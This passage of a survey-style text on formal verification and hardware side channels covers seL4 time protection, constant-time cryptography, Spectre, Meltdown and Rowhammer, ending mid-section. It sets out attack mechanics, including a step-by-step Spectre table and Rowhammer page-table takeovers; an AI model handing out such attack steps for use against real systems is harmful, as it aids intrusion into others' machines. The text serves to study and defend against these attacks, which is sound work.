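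Work on the proof uncovered a mistake that earlier measurements had missed. A small amount of kernel data must stay shared between domains, and Ge and colleagues had tried to put it in a known cache state by reading all of it at every switch. Buckley and colleagues realised that this does not work, because what the cache keeps also depends on its replacement policy, which manufacturers rarely disclose. Varun Sethu later tried the same method for shared memory, but Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, reports that information still leaked.

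Nobody has yet proved that seL4 meets the theorem's conditions. The original plan was to track touched addresses, which makes every read change the model's state, but hundreds of existing lemmas depend on reads changing nothing. In June 2026, Sison counted more than 685 places where the proofs broke under this plan, excluding those his group had already fixed. The new plan uses a fixed set of permitted addresses and an invariant that the kernel never holds a reference outside that set. The proof of this invariant for the abstract specification was in progress and had not yet been extended to the C code. In September, Sison reported in *Where are we with time protection* that the new plan had removed the main cause of the breakages.

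The assumptions about hardware also need work. Padding is safe only if the fixed time is longer than the worst case, and in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (2026), Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues were still establishing reliable timings for individual instructions. The Munich company PlanV is working with the seL4 researchers to verify the circuit that implements fence.t, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* page. In 2024, Gernot Heiser told the seL4 mailing list that time protection was experimental and not in the main version of the kernel.

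### Constant-time code

Time protection does not make a program's own running time independent of its secrets. If a server answers sooner for some keys than for others, a remote client can measure the difference, and flushing between domains does not prevent this. Cryptographers deal with this by writing constant-time code.

The name is slightly misleading, because few people try to prove anything about time. They use a leakage model, which lists what an observer might learn from a run. In the usual one, he sees which way every branch goes and every memory address the program uses, but not the data. Write L(x, k) for this record when the program runs on public input x and secret k. The code is constant-time if, for every x and every pair of secrets k and k′,

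L(x, k) = L(x, k′).

This property is noninterference with L as the observation. The eight-byte comparison violates it because its number of loop iterations depends on the secret. A table lookup indexed by a secret byte also violates it, because the memory address depends on that byte.

*Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) showed how to check the condition automatically. Its tool combines two copies of a program, gives them the same public input and different secrets, and tries to prove that they agree at every branch and memory access. HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library that Firefox uses, relies on types instead. Its secret integers have a type with no operation for branching on the value or using it as an address, so code that does either will not compile.

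A theorem of this kind protects a secret from an attacker who can measure running time only if we also assume that the processor takes the same time for any two runs that have the same L and start from the same hardware state. Programmers can also get the code wrong. OpenSSL's developers wrote a "constant-time" repair for Lucky 13, an attack that distinguishes encrypted packets by how long a server takes to reject them. Cock and colleagues found that the repaired version still leaked considerably on Arm. They got better protection by having the operating system delay each answer to a fixed time, which added 10 microseconds, compared with 60 for the repair. Nobody had verified the OpenSSL code, so this was a failure of testing rather than proof. The next three cases are more serious because they concern the assumption about the processor.

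### Division, prefetching and processor frequency

On many processors, dividing large numbers takes longer than dividing small ones. A leakage model that records only branches and addresses omits this difference. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2024) reported divisions of secret values in the reference code for Kyber, an encryption scheme intended to resist quantum computers, which the American standards agency NIST has adopted as ML-KEM. They recovered secret keys on a Raspberry Pi 2 and a small Arm microcontroller, within minutes for one of the two vulnerable places in the code and within a few hours for the other. The reference code was not verified, and researchers at the company Cryspen came across the first division while building a verified version. The leakage model is easy to repair by treating the numbers in a division as visible to the observer, as some tools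 already did.

The omission that GoFetch exploits is harder to repair. An ordinary prefetcher predicts the next address from those a program has already used. Apple's M-series processors also have a prefetcher that uses the data in memory. If a value resembles an address, the hardware may fetch whatever is stored there, even if the program never uses the value as an address. In *GoFetch*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose inputs that made an intermediate result resemble an address only if their guess about part of the key was right, then checked the cache for signs of a fetch. On an M1, they extracted keys from OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman code, the Go language's RSA code, and implementations of Kyber and the signature scheme Dilithium.

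The programmers had written all four to be constant-time, without a machine-checked proof. A proof in the usual model would have made no difference, because the program's own branches and addresses were already the same for every key, and the hardware made the extra access by itself. On the later M3, software can switch this prefetcher off by setting a bit that Arm provides for code whose timing must not depend on data. A verifier can then rely on documented behavior instead of guessing about the microarchitecture, although someone still has to find out whether the chip behaves as documented.

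Hertzbleed defeats even a model that counts every clock cycle correctly. A modern processor slows its clock when it draws too much power, and the power depends slightly on the data, for example on how many bits change from one value to the next. Two runs can therefore take the same number of cycles but different amounts of time. In *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022) attacked SIKE, another encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. They sent a server inputs chosen so that, if a guess about the key was right, a long stretch of the computation produced only zeros. Computing with zeros takes less power, so the processor ran faster and the answers came back sooner. The researchers recovered the full key over a network from two implementations, Cloudflare's in about 36 hours and Microsoft's in about 89.

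Both implementations were carefully programmed to be constant-time, but neither had a machine-checked proof of this. Cloudflare and Microsoft responded by rejecting the special inputs, and within weeks mathematicians broke SIKE for unrelated reasons. The general problem remains. If the leakage model included power, almost every operation on a secret would count as a leak, and hardly any useful program would pass. Users can fix the processor's frequency instead, but this slows programs considerably. For most code, the practical answer is that an attack would be hard because the differences are tiny and SIKE was an unusually good target, which may well be true but is not supported by any theorem.

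### Compilers that put the leak back

Even if source code is proved constant-time, a compiler can undo that property, because it has to preserve the program's results but not its timing. Programmers often avoid branching on a secret bit by turning it into a mask of all zeros or all ones and combining the mask with a number. An optimising compiler may detect that only two outcomes are possible and use a branch instead, to try to make the code faster.

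Antoon Purnal of the company PQShield showed in 2024 that some versions of the Clang compiler added a branch on the secret to the Kyber reference code, though the source had none. By timing decryptions, his demonstration recovered a complete key for the smallest version of ML-KEM in about ten minutes. The code had no constant-time proof, but a proof about the source would have been true and would not have stopped the attack. *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) tested 44,604 combinations of library code, compiler, settings and processor type, and found leaks that compilers had introduced into several well-regarded libraries.

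Verifiers know how to close this gap. They can check the compiled code or prove that the compiler preserves the property. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020) proved this for a modified version of CompCert in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*. Few projects ship code built with such a compiler, partly because mainstream compilers produce faster programs.

### Proofs down to the circuit

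Another way to avoid guessing what a processor leaks is to include its circuit in the proof. This is feasible for a hardware security module, a small device that holds a key and performs a few operations with it. In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022) let the observer see the device's output wires at every clock cycle. They prove that a simulator that can query the specification, but has no other access to the secret, could produce exactly the same signals at the same cycles. The signals therefore reveal nothing beyond the specification's answers. The proof would fail for the eight-byte comparison, because the simulator could not determine when to send the rejection.

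Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2024) extended the method to larger devices in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*. One device signs certificates and consists of 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of circuit description. They proved that it leaks nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows. The proof needs no separate assumptions about branches, division or prefetchers, because the circuit description includes everything the processor does in each cycle. However, the processors are small and far simpler than those that GoFetch and Hertzbleed exploited. The model measures time in clock cycles and excludes power consumption and electromagnetic emissions.

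## Speculative execution and Spectre

Before 2018, known timing attacks revealed only data that a program was computing with, so programmers could concentrate on protecting their cryptographic code. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, which can also expose data that is stored in memory but not being used in a computation. Both attacks make a processor briefly run instructions whose results it will discard, then recover a secret from the traces those instructions leave in the cache. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) lists Intel, Arm, AMD, MIPS, IBM and Oracle among the vendors with affected products.

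### Why processors guess ahead

A processor may have to wait hundreds of cycles for a value from main memory. If the program's next branch depends on that value, the processor can't yet determine which instructions to run. Fast processors therefore predict which way the branch will go, usually from a record of which way it went before, and start running the instructions on that path, a technique called speculative execution. According to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), a processor that predicted correctly keeps the results and has saved time. If it predicted wrongly, it restores its registers from a checkpoint and has lost little time compared with waiting.

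Researchers call the discarded work transient execution. After the processor discards it, the registers and main memory are as they would have been without the guess, but the cache still holds any lines that the transient instructions fetched. *Spectre Attacks* notes that people had assumed wrong guesses did not affect security, because processors were designed to undo them.

### A bounds check that fails too late

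Murray and van Oorschot illustrate the problem with two lines of C:

```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN){
   r = a[i]; }
```

They consider the claim that this code can change only the parts of the cache that could hold i, r or the array a. Someone could prove this claim in a formal model of the code and the cache. They write that since 3 January 2018 it would be unwise to believe it of a real chip, because the processor may transiently load a[i] even when i is far beyond the end of the array.

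That load alone gives little away. The cache reveals which address the processor used, and the attacker chose the address himself. To learn the value stored there, he needs code that uses r to compute a second address. The version of Spectre in Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, has such a line inside the same bounds check. In the notation used here it reads:

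```
   temp &= B[r * 64];
```

On a chip with 64-byte cache lines, each possible value of the byte r corresponds to a different line of the array B. Suppose that a has 16 elements, that a secret byte with the value 42 is stored where a[1000] would be, and that the attacker can choose i.

| Step | Under the ISA | In the cache |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker runs the code many times with i below 16, which trains the branch predictor | The test succeeds and the code reads a[i] | Lines of a and B are present |
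| He evicts B and ARRAY_LEN by reading other data | Ordinary reads | No line of B is present |
| He runs the code with i = 1000, and the processor has to fetch ARRAY_LEN from memory | The test has not finished | No line of B is present |
| The processor guesses that the test will succeed and loads a[1000] | This load never happens | The line with the secret is present |
| It computes 42 × 64 and loads B[2688] | This load never happens | Line 42 of B is present |
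| ARRAY_LEN arrives and the processor discards its work | The test fails and r keeps its old value | Both lines are still present |
| The attacker times a read from each of the 256 lines of B | 256 ordinary reads | Only line 42 is a hit |

The attacker now knows that the byte is 42 and can go on to the next address.

Meltdown gets past the hardware's permission check in much the same way. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (Walter, Athanasiou and Manolios, 2025) describes a program that tries to load a byte of the operating system's memory and immediately uses it to choose the address of another load. The chip works on both loads while it checks the permission. When the check fails, the program gets an exception instead of the byte, but the second load has left a line in the cache. Operating systems at the time commonly mapped the kernel's memory and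 that of other programs into every program's address space. Meltdown could read kernel data at about 500 kilobytes a second.

### The theorem stays true

A verifier could correctly prove that the bounds-checked code is memory-safe, meaning that no run reads outside the bounds of a. In an ISA-level model, the bounds check fails for i = 1000 and the code reads nothing. The real chip's registers and memory go through exactly the states that the model allows, so the inclusion Runs(S) ⊆ Runs(M) holds for everything the model records, but it failed in the attack on Prosper. Mcilroy and colleagues point out that transient execution can never permanently change registers or memory, so Spectre only lets an attacker read.

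People who verified software had left speculation out of their models, but people who verified processors had often included it. Guanciale, Balliu and Dam, two of whom had taken part in the attack on Prosper, mention in *InSpectre* (2019) decades of proofs about pipelined processors, some of which included speculation. These proofs showed that a pipelined processor computes the same results as one that runs instructions one at a time. They represented transient instructions but still missed the leak because they covered only results.

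Walter and colleagues therefore want a stricter definition of a correct processor. They add an imaginary instruction to the ISA that reports whether an address is in the cache. For an address that the program may access, the ISA allows either answer, so chip designers can build any cache they like. For any other address, the answer must be no. A chip that lets Meltdown leave traces of kernel memory in the cache then fails to implement the ISA. Spectre needed a second, more complicated definition. So far they have tried both definitions on minimal processor models, using automated tests.

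Read access can also lead to write access if a system's safety depends on keeping something secret. Davoli, Avanzini and Rezk (2024), in *On Kernel's Safety in the Spectre Era*, studied operating systems that place the kernel's code and data at random addresses, so that an attacker who finds a bug in a system call does not know which addresses to target. They proved that, without speculation and side channels, the attacker has only a small chance of making the kernel access memory it should not, provided the address space is large enough. A wrong guess may normally crash the system, but a transient access to a wrong address does not, and the cache reveals whether the address held readable data. The attacker can therefore keep guessing until he finds his target, then use the bug to overwrite it.

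Davoli and colleagues repaired the result with barriers that stop the processor from running unsafe loads transiently. They proved that, with these barriers, a kernel that is safe without speculation remains safe with it. However, the kernel's safety without speculation must not depend on address randomization.

### Isolation by programming language

Memory-safe languages check array bounds and types so that one part of a program cannot read another part's private data. Some research operating systems relied on these checks alone and ran all their processes in a single address space. Web browsers relied on them to separate code from different sites within one process.

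Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked at Google on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, concluded that such isolation no longer keeps data secret on current hardware. They argue that in most languages with a clock, one can write a "universal read gadget", a procedure that takes any address in the process and returns the bits stored there. The procedure is well typed, so a type checker accepts it, and a theorem that well-typed programs never read out of bounds still holds for the language. They built working examples in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in browsers. The C++ version leaked over 1,000 bytes a second with 99.99 per cent accuracy, and the JavaScript version over 10 bytes a second using only a coarse clock.

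Making clocks coarser does not solve the problem, because an attacker can amplify a small timing difference until any clock can measure it. The team also tried changing the code that V8 generates, and measured the slowdown on Octane, a JavaScript benchmark.

| Defence | What it is meant to stop | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier at every branch | Mispredicted bounds and type checks | 2.8x |
| Retpolines, which replace indirect jumps | Jumps to a target the attacker chose | 1.52x |
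| Masking array indices | Mispredicted bounds checks | 10 per cent |
| Masking every load that follows a check | Mispredicted bounds and type checks | 19 per cent |

Masking constrains an index with arithmetic instead of a branch, so the processor has nothing to predict. The code multiplies the index by a number that is 1 if the index is in bounds and 0 otherwise, so an out-of-bounds index becomes 0. On the correct path the multiplication changes nothing, and an optimiser can therefore treat it as redundant. One engineer added an optimisation to V8 that unintentionally removed some of the defences.

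Mcilroy and colleagues sketched a proof that masking every load protects against mispredicted branches, because any address that the masked program loads transiently is either a harmless fixed one or one that it could also load normally. But processors make other predictions too. When a program jumps to a computed address, many processors look up the likely target using only part of the jump's own address. An attacker can therefore use one jump to train the predictor to mispredict another, which may land in the middle of some code, past the masking instructions. Processors also predict that a load does not depend on an earlier write that is still in progress. If that prediction is wrong, the load gets an out-of-date value. The team called this Variant 4 and wrote that it "defeats everything we could think of".

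Chrome shipped some of these defences for a few versions, then moved to running different sites in separate processes. This is one team's judgement about one large codebase in 2019, but the team had built both the attacks and the defences, and it gave up a less resource-intensive design because of what it found. Separate processes do not give complete protection either, because Meltdown read across process boundaries, and on some Intel chips a program could train the jump predictor for another program that shared its core.

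### Whether Spectre broke seL4's proof

seL4's developers exclude timing channels from their proof of information-flow security, and Spectre attacks normally leak secrets through a timing channel. But Böhme writes that Spectre "violates the verified property" in that proof.

seL4's developers are right on the literal question. The theorem concerns only values in the kernel's storage, and Spectre changes none of them, so the theorem still holds on a vulnerable chip. Böhme himself describes the property, in the same sentence, as one about storage channels. Spectre contradicts the broader claim that many readers take from the theorem, that one domain cannot learn another's secrets. That claim was already false in 2014, when Cock and colleagues measured how much seL4 leaked through the cache.

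Spectre made the timing channels excluded from seL4's proofs much more important. Earlier timing attacks needed either a program that leaked on purpose or a victim whose normal computation depended on the secret. A user who read seL4's assumptions in 2013 could reasonably have decided to protect the cryptographic code and not worry about timing anywhere else. After Spectre, a victim could leak data that it had access to but never used. The published assumption was accurate, but no reader could have judged from it how much the proofs left out.

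The kernel's functional-correctness and integrity theorems still hold, as they do with other timing leaks. Integrity in seL4 also does not depend on hiding addresses from an attacker, whereas it did in the kernels that Davoli and colleagues studied.

### Contracts between hardware and software

Spectre also undermined proofs that code is constant-time. The usual leakage model records the branches and addresses on the path a program actually takes, but the cache also reflects paths the processor executed by mistake. Adding mispredicted branches to the model would address only one kind of speculation, and others would raise the same problem. Guarnieri and colleagues instead proposed that a processor come with a formal statement of everything it may leak, which they call a hardware-software contract.

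Let C(p, s) be the contract trace of a program p that starts in state s. It lists, step by step, everything that the contract permits the processor to reveal. Let H(p, s) be what an attacker observes of the real hardware during the same run, such as the contents of the caches and predictors. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p and every pair of starting states s and s′,

C(p, s) = C(p, s′) implies H(p, s) = H(p, s′).

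If two runs have the same contract trace, the hardware must look the same to the attacker in both. The contract guarantees nothing about runs with different traces. A contract that includes more in its traces is therefore easier for chip designers to satisfy and harder for programmers to work with.

In the bounds check example, suppose two states differ only in the secret byte, which is 42 in one and 43 in the other, and i is 1000 in both. Under a contract that lists only the branches and addresses on the correct path, both traces contain a failed test and no loads from the arrays, so they are equal. But the attacker finds line 42 of B in the cache in one case and line 43 in the other, so a processor that speculates without protection violates this contract.

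Guarnieri and colleagues define another contract that also follows each wrong branch for a limited number of steps before rolling back. Its traces include the transient loads from B[2688] and B[2752], so they differ, and the processor does not violate this contract. The programmer can see from the contract alone that this code is unsafe and needs a barrier or a mask.

They also examined several proposals for hardware that speculates more safely, for example by delaying loads until the processor is certain to keep them, or by tracking data loaded transiently. They proved which contracts each design satisfies, using a simplified mathematical model of an out-of-order processor, which starts instructions as soon as their inputs are ready.

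| What the contract lists | Which modelled processors satisfy it | What is left to the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Branches and addresses on the correct path | An in-order processor without speculation | Ordinary constant-time code |
| Branches, addresses and loaded values on the correct path | Speculative processors with the proposed protections | Bounds checks around untrusted code |
| Branches and addresses on correct and mispredicted paths | Speculative processors with or without the protections | Keeping secrets out of mispredicted paths as well |

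The contract in the middle row permits the processor to reveal every value that the program loads on the correct path, but requires it to hide values that the program loads only transiently. That is enough for a browser that runs untrusted code, because the code never loads the secret on the correct path.

Hardware that protects only transiently loaded data is not enough for cryptography. If a program loads a key during normal execution and code run after a mispredicted branch uses it as an address, the key can leak. Guarnieri and colleagues concluded that constant-time programs still need extra checks or barriers on all the "secure speculation" designs they studied.

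### One proof about the program, one about the processor

A contract lets two groups of people work separately. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, sets out how their results fit together. The programmer proves that for any two states s and s′ that differ only in private data,

C(p, s) = C(p, s′).

The chip designer proves that the processor satisfies the contract. Therefore H(p, s) = H(p, s′), so the attacker learns nothing about the private data. The programmer's proof does not involve caches or predictors, and the designer's proof covers every program.

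Reineke describes a small processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, or one if the divisor is 0 or 1. The attacker sees when each instruction finishes. The processor satisfies a contract that lists every divisor. Under that contract, a program may safely divide a secret by 7 but not 7 by a secret. The processor would violate a contract that listed only the number being divided, because dividing the same number by 0 and by 42 would produce the same trace but take different times.

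The result covers only what H records. Researchers can extend H to include other measurements, but only ones that someone has thought of. For example, Reineke reports a proof that Ibex, a small open-source processor, satisfies a contract about leaks through power consumption.

### Processors that researchers have checked

Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2023) published the first proofs for actual circuit designs in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts*. Their tool, LeaVe, checks a processor's register-transfer-level design, a description of the circuit that engineers can turn into a chip. They tested three simple open-source RISC-V processors, DarkRISCV, Sodor-2 and Ibex, against a family of contracts and found which contracts each processor satisfies. The attacker in their model sees when instructions finish.

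Checking a contract directly requires comparing the processor with a reference model of the ISA. Wang and colleagues showed that this comparison is unnecessary if the processor has separately been proved to compute correct results, because the contract trace can then be taken from the instructions it completes. For a simple two-stage processor, this cut the checking time from 33 hours to less than two. The most complex targets took just under 25 hours.

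Out-of-order processors are much harder to verify, and LeaVe failed even on a simplified one. In *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked a processor's designers to add monitoring circuits that help the verification tool and are left out of the finished chip. They tested one in-order and three out-of-order designs, along with five added defences. Their new method proved every secure design secure, while the standard method produced no proof for any of them within seven days. On BOOM, a larger open-source processor, their new method found attacks that came from several kinds of wrong guess. They write that scaling to more complex processors remains a challenge.

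One reason to model processors at the circuit level is that more abstract models tend to omit small components that can leak data. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack read other programs' data from the innermost data cache, and Intel responded by flushing that cache when the processor switched between programs. Attackers then read data from small buffers next to the cache, which the flush did not clear. A model that included the cache but not these buffers would have allowed a proof that the patch was sufficient.

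The most complete proof so far is by Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*. They designed a pipelined processor with branch prediction, interrupts, and input and output, and proved in the proof assistant Rocq that it computes correct results and that its timing reveals only what a constant-time contract lists. They then combined this with a proof about a program that implements the Salsa20 cipher. The final theorem is about the signals on the processor's wires in each clock cycle and does not mention the contract, so nobody has to trust that the contract is right. An error in it would have caused one of the two proofs to fail.

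Interrupts caused particular difficulty. An ISA usually lets a processor choose which instruction to finish before responding to an interrupt, so a processor could leak a secret bit by responding at once when the bit is 1 and later when it is 0. The ISA allows both choices, so an ordinary correctness proof would accept the design. Lau and colleagues require that some fixed function of public information could have produced every such choice.

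Their processor supports only a small subset of RISC-V instructions and runs one thread, from instruction memory that programs cannot change. The theorem does not cover power consumption or physical attacks. Unlike testing, it covers timing leaks in this design that nobody has thought of, as long as they show up in the cycle at which a signal changes.

### Commercial chips

No one has published a proof of this kind for a processor in an ordinary laptop, phone or server. Manufacturers keep their designs secret, and Reineke thinks the designs are probably too complex for even the manufacturers to verify internally with current methods. Researchers have derived a contract for CVA6, the open-source core that received the fence.t instruction, but they inferred it from a large set of tests, so it may be incomplete.

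Arm and Intel each offer a mode in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they work on, and RISC-V has a similar extension that needs no mode. These guarantees do not rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and Reineke describes turning them into precise contracts as an open research problem. On these chips, a machine-checked constant-time proof of a cryptographic library therefore shows that the code follows the constant-time rules, but the hardware does not guarantee that following them prevents timing leaks. HACL\* also assumes that integer multiplication is constant-time, but Lau and colleagues note that it is not on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors.

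Attackers have kept finding new routes despite years of patches, as Lau and colleagues wrote in 2026. Researchers who test commercial chips against contracts have also found previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors. But models have also helped researchers find vulnerabilities early. Guanciale and colleagues built a general model of out-of-order and speculative execution that reproduced all four known variants of Spectre and exposed three further potential vulnerabilities. In one of them, out-of-order execution can leak secrets without speculation, even from code that passes a constant-time check.

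They also examined a vendor's claim that processors such as Arm's Cortex-A53 were immune to Spectre because they fetch instructions speculatively but do not execute them speculatively. The model suggested that fetching alone might leak a secret. Reineke reports that researchers testing real Cortex-A53 chips later found a vulnerability linked to speculative execution.

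## Rowhammer and fault injection

Spectre lets an attacker read memory but never changes it. Rowhammer does change it: a program that reads one address often enough can flip bits at other addresses, including ones it has no permission to write. Nearly every formal model of software rules this out. Memory in such a model is a function m from addresses to values, and writing v to address x gives a new function m′ with

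m′(x) = v, and m′(y) = m(y) for every y ≠ x.

In the formal model, reading memory changes nothing. Verifiers seldom list this as an assumption because it is part of how they define memory, and Murray and van Oorschot describe it as implicit in the model.

### How a memory cell keeps a bit

Almost all computers use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) as main memory. A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a capacitor, behind a transistor that acts as a switch. The cells form grids called banks. All the cells in one row of a bank share a control wire, the wordline. To read anything in a row, the hardware raises the voltage on its wordline, which connects every cell in the row to a buffer. This drains the cells, so the buffer immediately writes their contents back. Engineers call this activating the row. A bank can have only one active row at a time.

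Memory cells store data in capacitors, which leak charge. The standard for DDR3, the usual memory of the early 2010s, guarantees that a cell holds its value for at least 64 milliseconds, and the memory controller refreshes every row within that time. Refreshing a row is electrically the same as activating it.

Activating a row also makes cells in nearby rows leak slightly faster. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, traced this to the changing voltage on the wordline. They did not examine individual devices on the chips, but they suggested, among other causes, that the voltage change partly turns on nearby transistors. One activation does no harm, but a program can activate a row about 1.1 million times in 64 milliseconds, and a weak cell nearby may lose too much charge before its next refresh. The refresh then reads the wrong value and writes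 it back at full strength.

### What Kim and colleagues measured

The program that flips bits is a few instructions long. It reads addresses X and Y, flushes both from the cache so the next reads go to DRAM, and repeats. X and Y are in different rows of the same bank, so the controller has to close one row to open the other. On a single 2-gigabyte module, the program flipped about 16,000 to 23,000 bits with each of three Intel processors and 59 with an AMD one. When the researchers read only X, the row stayed open and no bits flipped.

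They then tested 129 modules from the three major manufacturers on custom hardware and flipped bits in 110 (85 per cent), including every module made in 2012 or 2013. Most of the unaffected modules were among the oldest. In the three modules they studied most closely, the first errors appeared after 139,000, 155,000 and 284,000 activations within one refresh interval.

Server memory usually has an error-correcting code (ECC), which typically corrects one wrong bit in a 64-bit word and detects two. In one module, 9.7 million words had a single flipped bit, but 181,856 had two, 2,248 had three and 18 had four. Such a code cannot correct the words with two flipped bits, and it may not detect the errors in those with three or four.

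Memory chips vulnerable to Rowhammer failed to meet their own standard. In the attack on Prosper, by contrast, Arm's manual had warned that the result was unpredictable, and in Spectre, processors computed the documented results. A verifier who modelled memory as a simple table had described the documented chip correctly, but the chips people could buy did not reliably behave that way.

### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

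An attacker can do more with these flips than cause crashes, because he can produce them predictably, as Mutlu (2023) stresses in *Retrospective*. The attacker can first look for a weak cell in his own memory, then try to get the operating system to put something valuable there.

Seaborn and Dullien (2015) built two working attacks this way. One escaped from Native Client, Chrome's sandbox for untrusted machine code. The other targeted page tables. The attacker fills memory with page tables for his own program and hammers until a bit flips in one of the physical addresses they contain. The changed entry may give him write access to another of his page tables. He can then write any entries he likes and reach all of memory.

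The attack on Prosper also got a bad entry into a page table, but by making the hypervisor check the wrong value. With Rowhammer, the hypervisor can read the true value and correctly approve it, and the entry can still change afterwards. The repaired proof doesn't rule this out, because its model includes a cache but still assumes that memory cells keep their values.

Rowhammer threatens more of seL4's theorems than Spectre does, because functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality all depend on the model of memory. seL4's published assumptions do cover Rowhammer, since they include the assumption that the hardware works as the model predicts. But in 2009, when the team finished the first proof, nobody reading that assumption would have thought of a program that could change the contents of memory by repeatedly reading from it.

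### Defences up to 2025

The obvious defence is to refresh more often. For the worst module in their sample, Kim and colleagues would have had to refresh 7.8 times as often to remove every error, which costs time and power. They proposed a random defence instead: whenever the controller opens or closes a row, it occasionally refreshes the neighbours as well. Suppose that a neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a refresh at each activation. The probability that it misses all of 139,000 chances is

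(1 − 0.001)^139,000 ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰.

For DDR4, the next generation, manufacturers instead built secret circuits into the chips, called target row refresh (TRR), which look for rows with many activations and refresh the rows beside them. Rowhammer then seemed to have faded away, according to Google's *Introducing Half-Double* (2021). In 2020, however, the TRRespass attack got past TRR by spreading accesses over more rows than the circuits could track, and in 2021 the SMASH attack did so from JavaScript.

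Memory cells have become easier to disturb because manufacturers pack them more tightly. The number of row activations needed to flip a bit has fallen from over 100,000 on DDR3 to tens of thousands on modern chips. Tests published in 2025 covered 30 DDR4 server modules made between 2017 and 2022. Researchers flipped bits in all 30 using special test hardware and in 24 of them on an Intel server, with error correction switched off.

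DDR5 memory resisted Rowhammer attacks for longer. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zürich and Google published Phoenix, an attack that flipped bits in all 15 of the DDR5 modules they tested, all made by SK Hynix. They had identified refresh intervals in which the built-in defence did little monitoring. They gained full control of one desktop computer in under two minutes. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack but reduced speed by about 8 per cent.

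Graphics memory is also vulnerable to Rowhammer. In July 2025, a group at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, an attack that flipped eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 card. Flipping a single well-chosen bit in a neural network's weights cut its image-recognition accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Nvidia advised customers to switch on error correction, which slows the card and uses some of its memory.

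In 2024, JEDEC, the industry's standards body, added a more systematic, optional defence to DDR5. The chip counts the activations of every row and signals the controller to pause when a count gets too high. It no longer has to guess which rows are under attack, but it still has to refresh the right neighbours.

### Putting the faults into the model

Berger and Naseredini, in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, a draft from 2026, asked what one could still prove if memory accesses may flip bits. They use a small programming language with assignments, conditionals and loops, and change only how it accesses memory. Normally, a read returns a value and a write returns a new memory. In their version, the results are probability distributions:

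read: (location, memory) → distribution over (value, memory)

write: (location, value, memory) → distribution over memories

Each access first does what it should and then triggers a random fault, which may change other locations. The program therefore has a probability distribution over possible runs instead of a single run.

A few tiny programs from the draft show how much can go wrong. In the first, x and y are in adjacent rows:

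```
x := 1; while (0 = 0) do y := y + 1
```

In an ordinary model x is 1 forever, because nothing writes to it again. Here every access to y may flip a bit of x, so the probability that x is still 1 falls with each iteration. The second program also has x and y in adjacent rows:

```
x := y; x := x; if x = y then skip else P
```

The test should always succeed, so a compiler could delete P as dead code. But the accesses to x disturb y, and if y changes after the first assignment, the machine may run P.

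Berger and Naseredini study a defence that keeps important data far apart. Activating a row disturbs only rows within a short distance, which they call the blast radius. In their example the radius is three, so a row can disturb the rows one and two places away but none at three or more. An operating system can therefore leave two unused guard rows between any two important rows. Existing defences already use guard rows, for instance to separate the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs.

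Their main theorem has three hypotheses:

- A fault triggered by an access to x changes nothing outside x's blast radius. Inside it, any corruption may happen with any probability, including certainty.
- No protected location lies within the blast radius of a protected location. The second program violates this if x and y are both protected.
- Every location that the program reads or writes is protected.

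To see why the third is necessary, suppose that only x is protected and that z happens to be in the row next to it:

```
z := z + 1; if x = 0 then skip else P
```

The layout of the protected data is fine, since there is only one protected location. The program still damages x through z.

Under these hypotheses, for any starting memory and any number of steps n, the run with faults agrees with the ordinary run after n steps, with probability 1, on the part of the program still to be executed, the contents of protected memory and the list of accesses so far. The proof is by induction on n. If the two runs agree after some step, they make the same access next, and they get the same value because the location is protected by the third hypothesis. By the first hypothesis, any fault stays within its blast radius, which by the second contains no protected location, so the runs still agree. The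 proof assistant Lean has checked the whole argument.

A separated program that satisfies noninterference without faults also satisfies it with them, because an observer who sees only protected behaviour learns nothing extra from the faults. A program that copies a secret into a public variable leaks it with or without Rowhammer. Protecting only the public variables isn't enough, because a bit flip in a secret variable can change which branch the program takes.

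The theorem makes no assumption about how likely flips are, which is its main strength. It requires faults to depend only on the current memory and the set of locations at risk, but real Rowhammer depends on history, since charge drains over many activations. Berger and Naseredini call this a genuine restriction and expect the proof to extend to faults that depend on past accesses. That seems likely, because the argument uses only where faults can occur, but they have not proved it. The language also has no concurrency, so covering an attacker's program running beside the victim's would require treating the two as a single program and separating all of the attacker's rows as well. The model leaves out the physics of the cells, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro has proposed including in proofs.

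One example in the draft's unchecked prose contains an error. A loop lowers x by 1 each time until x reaches 17, but with probability p a fault first raises x by 2. The draft concludes that the loop may run forever for any p strictly between 0 and 1. But the net effect of each pass is to raise x by 1 with probability p and lower it by 1 otherwise, and such a random walk is certain to reach 17 eventually unless p is greater than ½. The error doesn't affect the theorem. Lean did not catch it because Berger and Naseredini did not formalise limiting probabilities like this one.

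### If the blast radius is too small

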